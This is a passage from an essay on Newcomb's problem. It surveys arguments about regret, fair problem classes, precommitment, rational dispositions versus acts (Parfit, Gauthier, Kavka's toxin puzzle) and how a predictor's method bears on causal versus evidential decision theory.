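Yudkowsky suspects that philosophers defend two-boxing partly because they have no real money at stake. He asks readers to imagine that their daughter has a disease that is 90 per cent fatal. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20 per cent chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95 per cent chance. In another version, an asteroid is heading for Earth. The transparent box holds a deflector that works 10 per cent of the time, and the opaque box may hold one that always works.

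These examples rule out the attitude of someone like Asimov, who would give up a million dollars for a gesture, because few parents care more about being reasonable than about saving their child. But the examples don't strengthen the expected-value argument for taking one box. If the girl can take both serums, they work independently, and the Predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, her chance of a cure is about 86 per cent if her parent takes one box and 28 per cent if her parent takes both. One-boxing gives her the better chance only if the Predictor is right more than about 56 per cent of the time. The threshold in the original problem is 50.05 per cent. It is higher here because the lesser prize is worth much more relative to the greater one.

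When a child's life is at stake instead of money, one-boxing can also be a terrible mistake by a causal theorist's standards. If the opaque box is empty, a parent who takes only that box leaves behind the one medicine that might have saved the child. A causal theorist would take both serums out of love for the child, which is also why a one-boxer would take only one. The higher stakes test how sincerely people hold their views, but they don't give either side a new reason for its choice.

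Yudkowsky then asks whether the reader wishes with all her power that taking one box were the reasonable choice, and whether she would spend an extra hour looking for an argument for it if she were confident of finding a convincing one. He thinks this is an odd position, because people normally reason to find out which choice is best, not to justify one they have already picked. But a causal theorist would decline the extra hour. The Predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so a convincing argument for one-boxing would now only make her give up the lesser prize. She would wish that someone had convinced her before the Predictor made its forecast.

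### Four things Rachel might regret

Whether Rachel's wish conflicts with the envy principle depends on what she regrets, which might be her act, her disposition, her theory or her circumstances.

Rachel has little reason to regret taking the $1,000. When she learns that her account is empty, she is glad to have the money, since refusing it would have left her with nothing. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that a person can rationally do something she knows she will later regret, as in some problems that Andy Egan devised. Joyce thinks rationality requires only that she do what is best in light of her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Rachel doesn't need this defence, because the news about her account makes her no less pleased with her choice.

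It is harder to say whether she envies Irene's act, because the answer depends on how she imagines refusing the $1,000. If she keeps her own account as it is, she would have nothing, but if she imagines the full account that usually goes with refusing, she would have a million. The envy principle therefore counts against her act only if one has already rejected the causal theorist's approach, which is to hold her account fixed.

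Rachel wishes she had a different disposition, and *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) argues that this amounts to envying a choice. She wants to be one of the people who would refuse the $1,000, for whatever reason, rather than to have Irene's genes or way of thinking. Those people need not have anything else in common.

The philosopher Richard Chappell disagrees. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, he says that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice at all. On his view, Rachel would most like to have the disposition to refuse the $1,000 when the psychologist examines her, and then to take it anyway. She would leave with $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than Irene.

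One reader of Chappell's post replied that nobody can have this combination, because people act only from their dispositions. If Rachel were going to take the money, the Predictor would have detected whatever was going to make her take it. Yudkowsky rules out the combination by defining the type of decision someone makes as the act she finally performs, not any resolution she forms along the way. He recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station. The rabbi thought this was acceptable as long as he intended to buy petrol when he turned in and then changed his mind. Yudkowsky assumes that such tricks don't fool the Predictor.

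If the Predictor sometimes errs, though, Chappell's combination is possible in the ordinary sense of "disposition", because a person with a strong tendency to refuse the money can still take it on one occasion. Even if the combination were impossible, that wouldn't show that Rachel should refuse. Another reader made this point by spelling out an argument from impossibility. Irene can't take the money, given her disposition, and nobody ought to do what they can't do, so it is false that Irene ought to take it. By the same reasoning, it is false that Rachel ought to refuse the money, because she can't. The argument therefore doesn't show that either of them chose badly.

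Chappell's objection therefore weakens the inference from envying a disposition to envying a choice. Rachel can want the disposition for what it gets her without valuing the act that goes with it. She can't have one without the other if the Predictor never errs, but people often want the benefits of something without its drawbacks.

She might also regret her theory, since she would have been rich if she had followed one that favoured refusing. Chappell imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose reasoning is above some minimal standard. Everyone would then have good reason to wish they reasoned worse, but this wouldn't make bad reasoning correct. William MacAskill makes a similar point about ethics in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Someone who learns that utilitarianism is true, and so tries to maximise everyone's wellbeing, may put people off and do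 less good, but the theory would still be true.

Joyce thinks that Rachel envies Irene's circumstances, which the envy principle allows. Yudkowsky accepts that people may envy someone's genes if the Predictor rewards genes, but he objects to treating the million as a similar circumstance. When people are deciding whether to jump off a cliff, he says, we shouldn't claim that refusing gives someone an unfair advantage. This comparison assumes too much, because a causal theorist agrees that jumping causes the injuries and counts them against it, but she denies that two-boxing causes the opaque box to be empty.

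Rachel's position still seems uncomfortable, even if she can answer each kind of regret. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) suggest that people who miss out in a Newcomb problem can be seen as absurd, which is a real drawback but doesn't make them irrational. If so, that may explain why Yudkowsky's advice to do the act one envies is so appealing, even to people who think Rachel chose correctly.

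### What a predictor can reward

Yudkowsky responds to cases like Chappell's demon by arguing that the demon punishes people for how they reason, while the Predictor responds only to what it expects them to choose. He contrasts the Predictor with beings who reward a gene or a particular way of reasoning.

| What the being rewards | Who gets the million | Would choosing differently help? |
|---|---|---|
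| A gene | Everyone with the gene | No |
| Choosing whichever option comes last in the alphabet, for that reason | Only people who reason this way | Not without the right reasoning |
| A predicted choice | Everyone it expects to take one box, for any reason | One-boxers and two-boxers disagree |

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky also imagines a Predictor that hates the followers of some theory Q. It leaves the opaque box empty for them and puts the million there for everyone else. Everyone, including the followers of Q, then takes both boxes, because their choice has no connection with what is inside. The followers of Q end up poorer, but nobody would conclude that they chose badly.

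Nozick's original Predictor doesn't quite fit Yudkowsky's description, because it leaves no million for people it expects to decide by tossing a coin, even if they end up taking one box. Yudkowsky avoids this by assuming that the Predictor can also foresee coin tosses. The article *Newcomb's Problem* on Arbital, a website that explains technical ideas, makes the same assumption.

One-boxers can use the table to answer Lewis's charge that the Predictor pre-rewards irrationality, since the Predictor would pay a causal theorist who took one box as readily as anyone else who did. Two-boxers can reply, as they do about property E in Wells's example, that why the Predictor looks for a trait makes no difference to Rachel. If she lacked the trait, her account is empty either way.

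### Fair problems

Yudkowsky's distinction leads to a general test for when it is fair to judge people by their results. In 2010 he called a problem *decision-determined* if the rules for its outcomes refer to nothing about the chooser except what she chooses. The rules may refer to a choice before she makes it, and they may involve chance, so a problem with a Predictor that is right nine times in ten can pass the test.

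The test applies to the rules, not to the record of what happened to people, which can mislead. Suppose nearly everyone chooses vaccine A and is ill for a week, while a few people choose vaccine B and are ill for a month. The outcome would seem to depend only on the choice, even if people with a certain gene would be ill for only a day with vaccine B but none of them had ever taken it. In that case, the rules refer to the gene, and people who have it and know the facts should choose vaccine B.

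Newcomb's problem passes the test, but the smoking lesion does not, because the gene makes smokers' outcomes worse whatever they choose. One-boxers can therefore use the test to give a principled answer to Nozick, who asked why they reject dominance in the Predictor's case but accept it in cases of inherited disease.

Yudkowsky thinks causal theorists have a narrower standard of fairness. They excel at *action-determined* problems, in which the rules refer only to what the chooser has already done. He grants that there is some justice in holding people responsible only for what they have actually done. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this standard because the Predictor acts on a choice the person has yet to make.

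Yudkowsky describes an imaginary chooser called Gloria to show what his own standard favours. She works out which choice goes with the best average outcome under the rules, and makes it. She takes one box without believing that this changes what is in it. He says that nobody can systematically do better than Gloria in a decision-determined problem she fully understands, but he leaves open whether she is rational.

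Arbital's *Fair problem class* later gives a broader definition, under which a problem is fair if payoffs depend only on people's choices and policies. A policy includes what they would do in situations they may never reach. A problem that pays $10 to anyone who chooses X is fair, but one that pays only those who choose X because of its place in the alphabet is not.

Including policies in the test matters when both boxes are transparent, because people who would take the extra $1,000 after seeing the million usually never see the million. Yudkowsky's 2010 definition covers only choices that people definitely face, so this problem fails his test on a strict reading. It passes the broader test, which includes policies, so people who leave the $1,000 behind count as having done better in a fair contest.

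### Is the test drawn to suit one theory?

In a 2026 online debate, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critic of FDT imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. The reply is that a government could do the same to believers in any theory. Supporters of FDT therefore claim only that it does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that this claim depends on what it means for an outcome to depend only on someone's behaviour. If it means that the behaviour is evidence for the outcome, followers of EDT will often do better than followers of FDT. If it means that acting differently would have changed the outcome, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on box contents that the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a meaning on which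 followers of FDT do best in many fair problems, but he calls it "tailored to FDT". MacAskill adds that doing best in a class of problems is weak support for a theory if its defenders can't define the class or explain why it matters.

The test does more than help one theory, since it gives a sensible reason to disregard prizes for genes and punishments for beliefs. But it also counts the Predictor's forecast as a response to the person's choice, while a two-boxer regards the forecast as part of her circumstances. Someone who accepts the test has therefore already accepted most of the case for one-boxing.

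The test also has a difficulty that doesn't depend on CDT. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) describes how to construct, for any decision theory X, a problem that looks fair but makes X's followers do worse than someone else. A person may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box contains $2,000 if X forbids taking it and is empty if X permits taking it, and the person knows all this.

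| What theory X permits | What its followers get | What someone else could get |
|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

Whoever fills the opaque box here only has to work out what theory X permits, not predict the chooser, so everyone who plays finds the same contents. The followers of theory X therefore can't say, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that they had worse options. Gloria does no better if someone builds the problem around her own method, because whichever box she takes, the other one contains more. So nobody can do in every problem of this kind what Gloria is supposed to do.

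A defender of the test could refuse to count problems that mention a particular theory, or could compare how each theory's followers do in the version built around that theory, where none of them gets more than $1,000. Skalse considers another reply, that followers of different theories who know which theory they follow don't face the same problem, because they have different beliefs about what the opaque box contains. This reply would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. Rachel and Irene know what type of person they are, so on this view their winnings could not show which of them chose better.

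Yudkowsky also considers a more basic complaint. A critic might say that decisions are for bringing about good effects, so rewarding people for how they are going to decide is as arbitrary as rewarding them for believing that the sky is green. He answers that people constantly treat one another according to how they expect them to behave. In Derek Parfit's story of a stranded traveller, for example, rescue depends on whether a driver believes the traveller's promise, and even a faint blush from the traveller can affect what the driver does. Yudkowsky sees little use in calling such problems unfair if they are part of ordinary life.

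He claims that causal theorists who expect to meet such problems, and who don't value their theory for its own sake, will wish they decided as Gloria does, but he doesn't say he has shown CDT to be irrational. Joyce's Rachel already admits to a wish of this kind and still takes the $1,000.

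## Rational dispositions and rational acts

If Rachel could have changed herself before the psychologist examined her, CDT would have favoured becoming someone who refuses the $1,000. Some philosophers infer that she should also refuse it when the offer comes. Applied to the boxes, their argument is:

1. It is rational to acquire the disposition to take one box.
2. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
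3. So it is rational to take one box.

Nearly everyone agrees that acquiring the disposition to one-box is rational for someone who can do it before the prediction. They disagree about whether this makes it rational to act on the disposition once the box is full or empty.

### Precommitment and self-modifying machines

A causal theorist who knows that the Predictor will examine her tomorrow can still affect what it finds. If the Predictor is 90 per cent accurate, under CDT she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 today to bind herself to taking one box, because one-boxers win that much more on average than two-boxers. Schwarz calls the case for precommitment uncontroversial, but he denies that she would later *decide* to take one box. In his view, she would have turned her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan, so her taking one box wouldn't make one-boxing a rational choice.

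People find it hard to bind themselves firmly to a future choice, but a program that can edit its own code could do so easily. Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 essay that a machine built to take both boxes would rewrite itself to take one if it considered in advance that it might face Newcomb's problem. He wanted a decision theory that such a machine would have no reason to replace.

But a machine using CDT would rewrite itself to take one box only if the Predictor's information dated from after the rewrite. Suppose the machine can rewrite itself on Monday and will choose between the boxes on Friday. If the Predictor is going to copy its code on Tuesday, rewriting the code changes what the Predictor finds, so CDT favours a program that takes one box. If the Predictor copied the code on Sunday, nothing the machine does on Monday affects the copy, so CDT favours a program that takes both, even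 if the Predictor waits until Thursday to fill the box. A skilled Predictor might work out from Sunday's copy how the machine was going to rewrite itself, but the machine would treat that forecast as settled too.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a case in which the Predictor makes its forecast before the chooser is born. A chooser who follows CDT, even if she could bind herself at any moment of her life, would still take both boxes and get only $1,000. One-boxers may think it arbitrary that the right choice should depend on when the Predictor made its forecast. A causal theorist can answer that the timing matters because it determines whether the chooser could still influence the forecast. Yudkowsky is right that a machine using CDT would sometimes have reason to replace its theory, but a one-boxer would reject the replacement too.

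### Binding oneself just in case

In the standard story, people learn of the prediction only after the Predictor has made it. Schwarz discusses a proposal, which he attributes to Wolfgang Spohn, that people should bind themselves now to take one box in any Newcomb problem they might meet. He objects with a game called *Newcomb's Revenge*. The boxes look the same, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if it detected that the chooser would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem.

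Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon isn't predicting that choice. If neither the Predictor nor the demon makes mistakes, people get the following amounts.

| Disposition in the original problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

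Someone who played each game once would do slightly better with a disposition to take both boxes. Schwarz thinks the two games are equally far-fetched, so nobody can say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world. Supporters of one-boxing can't easily call Newcomb's Revenge unfair, since its payoffs depend only on what people choose and would choose, as Arbital's broader test requires.

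One reader of Schwarz's post replied that people constantly reward others they judge trustworthy, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while hardly anyone rewards those they judge untrustworthy. Schwarz suspected that such examples seem common only because they leave out much of what people care about, such as integrity, reputation and the other person's welfare. Someone who cares about these things may have good reason to keep her word whatever a predictor thinks. The reader is probably right that Newcomb's Revenge is rarer than Newcomb's problem, but the argument for a one-boxing disposition then depends on how often people face each kind of problem.

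### The stranded driver and the farmer

The stranded traveller's story, which philosophers call Parfit's hitchhiker, is also about trust. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He is a hopeless liar, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself. Once he was home, paying would only cost him money, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The other driver can tell, and leaves him stranded all night.

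He can't solve the problem by deciding now to keep his promise because, as Parfit argues, nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. CDT and EDT both favour refusing to pay. As in the transparent Newcomb problem, he already knows he has the benefit, so paying would neither cause it nor be evidence of it. He would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even at a cost to himself.

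Parfit thought paying would be irrational under what he calls the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. A man who accepts this theory should make himself trustworthy if he can, and should expect to act irrationally when he later pays. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*. He doesn't think it refutes the theory, because the man's bad night results from a disposition that he should get rid of by the theory's own standard.

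The philosopher David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion. He held that people should judge their dispositions by how well they can expect to do with them, and then judge their acts by whether they come from a rational disposition. He defended a policy called *constrained maximisation*. As Darwall (2022) describes it, a person who follows this policy keeps mutually beneficial agreements in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise does whatever is best for herself. Gauthier claimed both that it is rational to adopt this policy and that it is the correct theory of rational conduct. Darwall separates these claims, and the disputed inference is from the first to the second.

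Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends the step with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help only if he expects help in return, but the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the favour. The farmer is a poor deceiver, and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If the farmer always does what will be best for him from that moment on, both know he won't help, so each harvests alone.

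Gauthier argues that the farmer should think about whole courses of action. The most profitable course would be to give a sincere assurance and then break it. He might end up doing this if he changes his mind, but he can't *choose* it as a plan, because an assurance is sincere only if he intends to honour it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. When the time comes, his reason for helping is that helping is part of that course.

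Gauthier rejects the excuse that the farmer does as well as any rational person in his position could, which is like the two-boxers' claim that they took the most they could get. In his view, a rational person chooses among possible acts according to her reasons, and her rationality doesn't make the other acts impossible. If she follows her reasons successfully and still does worse than she might have, he suspects that she has misunderstood her reasons.

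This explains why the farmer can't plan to cheat. It is less clear why he should still follow the plan after his own harvest is in, when he already has everything he gave the assurance to get. Gauthier concedes that because people deliberate at different times, no account of reasons can guarantee that following those reasons will always make a person's life go as well as possible.

### Threats that go wrong

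Keeping a promise seems admirable, which may make Gauthier's conclusion easier to accept, so Parfit tested the inference on threats. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One becomes a *threat-fulfiller*, who carries out his threats even when doing so harms him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he forces the other man to work for him by threatening to set it off. The other man can escape by becoming a *threat-ignorer*, who refuses to give in to threats whatever the consequences. Threatening him is then pointless, because the bomber can see that he won't give in. It is rational for him to become a threat-ignorer, because the change carries only a small risk and will almost certainly end his slavery.

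Then the bomber has a memory lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, knowing that this will kill him, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it when giving up a coconut would have saved his life. Chappell uses a version of this story to argue against Yudkowsky in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*.

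In another of Parfit's cases, a robber says he will kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but Parfit denies that what the man does while insane is rational. Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour benefits him because it convinces the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore supposes that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does no good, but it comes from a useful disposition, so on Gauthier's view it is rational.

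Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer should refuse and die, but later revised his view. Parfit compares several versions of the principle and finds that none gives Gauthier the results he wants for both threats and promises.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if... | The mistaken threat | A promise one could secretly break |
|---|---|---|
| one had good reason to acquire it | Refuse and die | Keep it |
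| acquiring it has made one's life better overall | Give up the coconut, unless the disposition has brought greater benefits | Usually keep it |
| having it now makes one's life better | Give up the coconut | Break it |

The exception in the table matters because the disposition may have saved the man's life long ago. If so, acquiring it was good for him overall, even counting the death it is about to cause. He should therefore refuse the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed and he would soon be free. Parfit sees no reason why a past benefit should commit anyone to acting this way.

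Gauthier could avoid the result by considering only whether the disposition is useful now. But trustworthiness is useful mainly while people are negotiating agreements, and it can be a burden when they have to keep them. The same change would also remove the argument for taking one box, at least for a causal theorist, because the disposition can no longer benefit the chooser once the Predictor has made its forecast.

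Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, describes Gauthier's later view that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. The farmer meets this condition because he gained more from his neighbour's help than he loses by returning it. On this view, someone whose threat has failed should not carry it out if doing so would harm her greatly. Greene points out that the position works less well for threats, because people who would never carry out a failed threat can't use one to deter anybody.

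Parfit's island refutes the claim that it is *always* rational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire, but it doesn't refute one-boxing in the standard problem. The threat-ignorer knows that his disposition has failed and that acting on it will kill him, whereas a one-boxer has excellent grounds to think that hers has succeeded and that the million is in the box. She still needs some other argument for leaving the $1,000 behind.

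### Being paid to intend

Lewis and Gauthier had a similar disagreement about nuclear deterrence. They agreed that it could be rational for a country to form the intention to retaliate if this would prevent an attack. Gauthier argued that it would then be rational to retaliate if deterrence failed, because nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis denied this. Parfit sides with Lewis, arguing that the policy requires only the intention to retaliate. He thinks that when useful dispositions lead people to do harmful things, those acts are unwelcome side effects.

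Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* of 1983 separates intention from action more sharply. A billionaire offers someone a vial of poison that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the poison tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to be paid. The money would be in her account hours before the time for drinking, and she is free to change her mind after receiving it.

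The best outcome is to form the intention, collect the money and leave the poison alone. Kavka thought a rational person couldn't do this. She knows she will have no reason to drink by the afternoon, so she knows she won't, and she can't intend to do something she knows she won't do. Gauthier thought she could form the intention and should then drink the poison, because drinking is part of the best life compatible with having sincerely intended it. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but concluded that the resulting action is irrational and therefore useless to a rational player.

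The billionaire pays someone for intending at midnight to drink the poison, whereas the Predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects her final choice to be that box alone. Someone who sincerely intends to drink the poison can change her mind after midnight, keep her million and stay well. But if she sincerely intends to take one box and then takes both, she will usually find the opaque box empty, because a good Predictor will have foreseen the change. A person can therefore consistently take one box and refuse the poison. EDT favours this combination, since by the afternoon she can check her bank account, and drinking would tell her nothing more about whether the billionaire had paid.

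### Resolutions and strategies

Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that a rational person can make a resolution and then act on it *because* she made it. His *resolute chooser* could win the billionaire's million by resolving to drink the poison and then drinking it. Unlike Schwarz's automaton, she still makes a choice in the afternoon. Greene points out that she must make the resolution while it can still help. In the standard Newcomb's problem she learns of the prediction too late, so she has no earlier resolution to follow and takes both boxes.

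Meacham avoids this limitation by asking what a person *would* have bound herself to do if she had been able to. He was responding to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who showed in 2004 that the ability to bind oneself can be valuable even when nobody is predicting anything. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden and loses 10.

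Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so Eve does better by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. By that reasoning she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself in advance to stop after 100 pieces, she would have nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame her inability to bind herself, not the theory she follows. Meacham replies that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, so succeeding in it doesn't excuse her failure in the original, especially if another theory would keep her in Eden without any binding.

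His *cohesive decision theory* is one such theory. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem a person could face. To evaluate a strategy, she uses her initial credences, which Meacham suggests could be those she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. If w1, w2 and so on are the ways the world might be, *u* measures how much she values each, and *ic* gives her initial credences, the value of a strategy is

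*ic*(w1 : strategy) × *u*(w1) + *ic*(w2 : strategy) × *u*(w2) + …

The colon can stand for either a causal or an evidential connection. The agent then does what the best strategy prescribes for her current decision problem. A strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence, so she doesn't ignore what she has learned. A critic might ask why she should rely on her initial credences when she knows better. Meacham answers that this objection assumes she ought to maximise expected value by her current credences, which his theory rejects.

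Greene thinks the theory fails on either reading of the colon. On the evidential reading, it favours giving up smoking in the smoking lesion case. The causal reading avoids this, but then a one-boxing strategy is useful only if it could still affect the prediction, and someone with no evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has already been made. With a nearly perfect Predictor and the usual payoffs, the theory favours one-boxing only if her initial credence that it hasn't been made is above about one in a thousand. Greene doubts that there is a definite answer to how confident she should be, and suggests that FDT may avoid the difficulty because it doesn't depend on causation or time in this way.

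### What the experiment varies

Greene's own approach, which he calls *success-first*, compares decision theories the way a pharmacologist compares treatments, by varying one thing, the *independent variable*, and measuring what difference it makes. Decision theorists do this in thought experiments, working out the results from the description of the problem. Greene thinks people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they imagine varying different things.

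| What the experiment varies | When it starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The act | When the person chooses | Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more |
| The decision theory | When the person can adopt a theory, before the prediction | People with a one-boxing theory usually get $1,000,000, and people with a two-boxing theory usually get $1,000 |

Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks a one-boxer doesn't need EDT. Varying the theory also supports different choices from EDT in other cases. It favours taking one box even when both boxes are transparent, and it favours smoking in the smoking lesion case, since neither the act nor the theory behind it affects who has the lesion.

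Greene takes his inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. According to standard game theory, neither answer is better, so the players should choose at random, which wins half the time. In practice a large majority of people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling thought that whichever rule works best is rational for that reason, whatever its justification. Greene likewise wants to find out which theories succeed before asking what principles lie behind them.

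Like Yudkowsky, Greene excludes problems that punish people for following a particular theory. He also stipulates that people have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, so that a theory doesn't fail merely because the people following it are mistaken or slow. He suspects that even then no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

Greene's main reason for varying theories is that bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all stop people from getting what they want, but it would be strange if being rational did too. Parfit doesn't find this strange, because circumstances can reward any kind of irrationality, as Chappell's demon does. Greene can give Yudkowsky's reply, which reopens the dispute over fair problems.

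Like Yudkowsky's self-modifying machine, Greene counts a theory's effects only from the time when someone could adopt it, a limit that some one-boxers won't like. If the Predictor made its forecast before the chooser was born, the theory she follows can't have affected the forecast. An experiment that still gave one-boxers the million would test whatever produced the chooser, which Greene calls an "agent generator", rather than how rationally she decides.

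### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander proposes a precise measure of a decision theory's success. He imagines a policy-maker who can get everyone in a population to follow the same theory, perhaps through education or regulation. If U(*d*) is the payoff a person would get were the policy-maker to impose theory *d*, the theory's score is E(U(*d*)), the average payoff across the population.

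He uses this measure to compare EDT and CDT with a new theory, *personal decision theory* (PDT). In his version of CDT, people choose the act with the best average effect across the population, while followers of PDT choose the act they expect to be best for them individually. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would be better off smoking and 40 per cent would be better off not smoking. If everyone followed CDT and knew these figures, everyone would smoke and 60 per cent would get their better outcome. If everyone followed PDT and knew which group they belonged to, everyone would get their better outcome.

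Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT, and PDT at least as well as any theory, under two conditions. People must be right about the quantities their theory uses, and a theory must affect their payoffs only through the acts it leads them to choose. The first condition is very demanding for PDT, because each person has to know exactly how each act would turn out for her.

Newcomb's problem violates the condition about payoffs, because the Predictor may respond to the theory people follow. CDT and PDT both favour taking two boxes, and EDT favours taking one if the Predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more likely the Predictor would be to expect two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Imposing CDT gives each person the extra $1,000 but lowers the chance of a full box by Δ, so with the usual sums

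E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000

CDT is therefore the better theory to impose if Δ is less than 0.001, and EDT is better if it is greater.

| Δ | Better theory to impose | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CDT | $1,000 |
| 0.0005 | CDT | $500 |
| 0.001 | Neither | $0 |
| 0.1 | EDT | $99,000 |
| 0.8 | EDT | $799,000 |

A follower of EDT also switches from two boxes to one at 0.001, but she compares how often the box is full for people who *in fact* take one box and for people who take two. Δ measures how forecasts would change if someone changed the theory people follow, and the two quantities can be very different. Suppose the Predictor relies on people's age and family background, and is right nine times in ten because these correlate with how people choose. Teaching everyone EDT would change neither, so the forecasts would stay the same and each person who switched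 from two boxes to one would lose $1,000. A Predictor with the same record could instead rely on brain activity that changes with how a person decides, and then teaching everyone EDT could make nearly all of them rich.

PDT scores the same as CDT here if the Predictor treats followers of the two theories alike. Sjölander adds that the best theory might involve chance. If the Predictor hardly reacted to a slight tendency to take both boxes but reacted strongly to a greater one, people would do best by taking both occasionally. Nozick's rule against choosing at random prevents this.

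### Teaching a rule and following it

A causal theorist can accept Sjölander's result and still think it rational to take both boxes. Imposing a theory is an act, and his measure compares the effects of such acts, so a policy-maker who followed CDT would teach people EDT whenever Δ was above 0.001. She could still believe that each of her students gives up $1,000 for nothing by taking only one box, since the boxes are already filled. Sjölander presents his measure as a way for policy-makers to choose which theory to teach. A student deciding what to take would need a further argument that the best theory to teach is also the right one to follow.

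Parfit thinks an argument for a theory cannot succeed by pointing to the benefits of believing it. Gauthier originally began with the Self-interest Theory, argued that people would do better if they believed his own theory instead, and concluded that his theory was correct. Shelly Kagan objected that the two theories are incompatible, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, the fact that it favours believing Gauthier's theory is no evidence that Gauthier's theory is true.

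Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone should believe a different theory. He admits that people would naturally like the truth about rationality to be simpler, but sees no reason to assume it is. CDT could be self-effacing in a world full of Predictors that responded to people's theories, and still be correct about which box to take.

This objection is most convincing for beliefs whose truth clearly doesn't depend on their usefulness, such as beliefs about the shape of the Earth. It is harder to say what would make a theory of choice correct other than helping people get what they want. Greene accepts that standard and judges theories by their results, while a causal theorist judges each act by its results. When a student who has learned to take one box faces the choice, Greene counts the $1 million she has probably gained by learning it, and the causal theorist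 counts the $1,000 she is about to leave behind.

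## How the prediction is made and why it matters

Most accounts of Newcomb's problem give the Predictor an excellent record but don't explain how it makes its predictions. The method matters because it affects what the chooser can work out about the prediction before she decides, and perhaps whether she can still influence it. The Predictor might rely on statistics about people like her, examine her brain, or run a copy of her and see what the copy does. Neal argues that CDT gives the right answer in each case, favouring two boxes if the Predictor uses statistics and one box if it runs a copy.

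### Predicting from statistics

Ahmed has described Newcomb's problem with a 90 per cent accurate Predictor as science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal replies that EDT and CDT disagree even when the Predictor is only 50.05 per cent accurate, and that someone with enough money and few scruples could predict much more accurately than that from ordinary data. Groups of people differ in nearly every habit, so they presumably differ in how often they take one box. A predictor could sort people into 16 groups using four facts, such as whether they come from North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These facts needn't influence the choice to help predict it. Height, for example, might help only because it indicates a person's sex.

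Neal has the Predictor make some predictions at random so that it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. If it always predicted the more common choice in each group, it would usually be more accurate about one than the other.

| Group | Share of population | Members who take one box | How often the Predictor forecasts one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Smaller | 20% | 55% | 100% |

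If the Predictor forecast the more common choice, it would correctly predict 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. With the forecasts in the table, it correctly predicts 77 per cent of each group, which gives one-boxing an evidential value of $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

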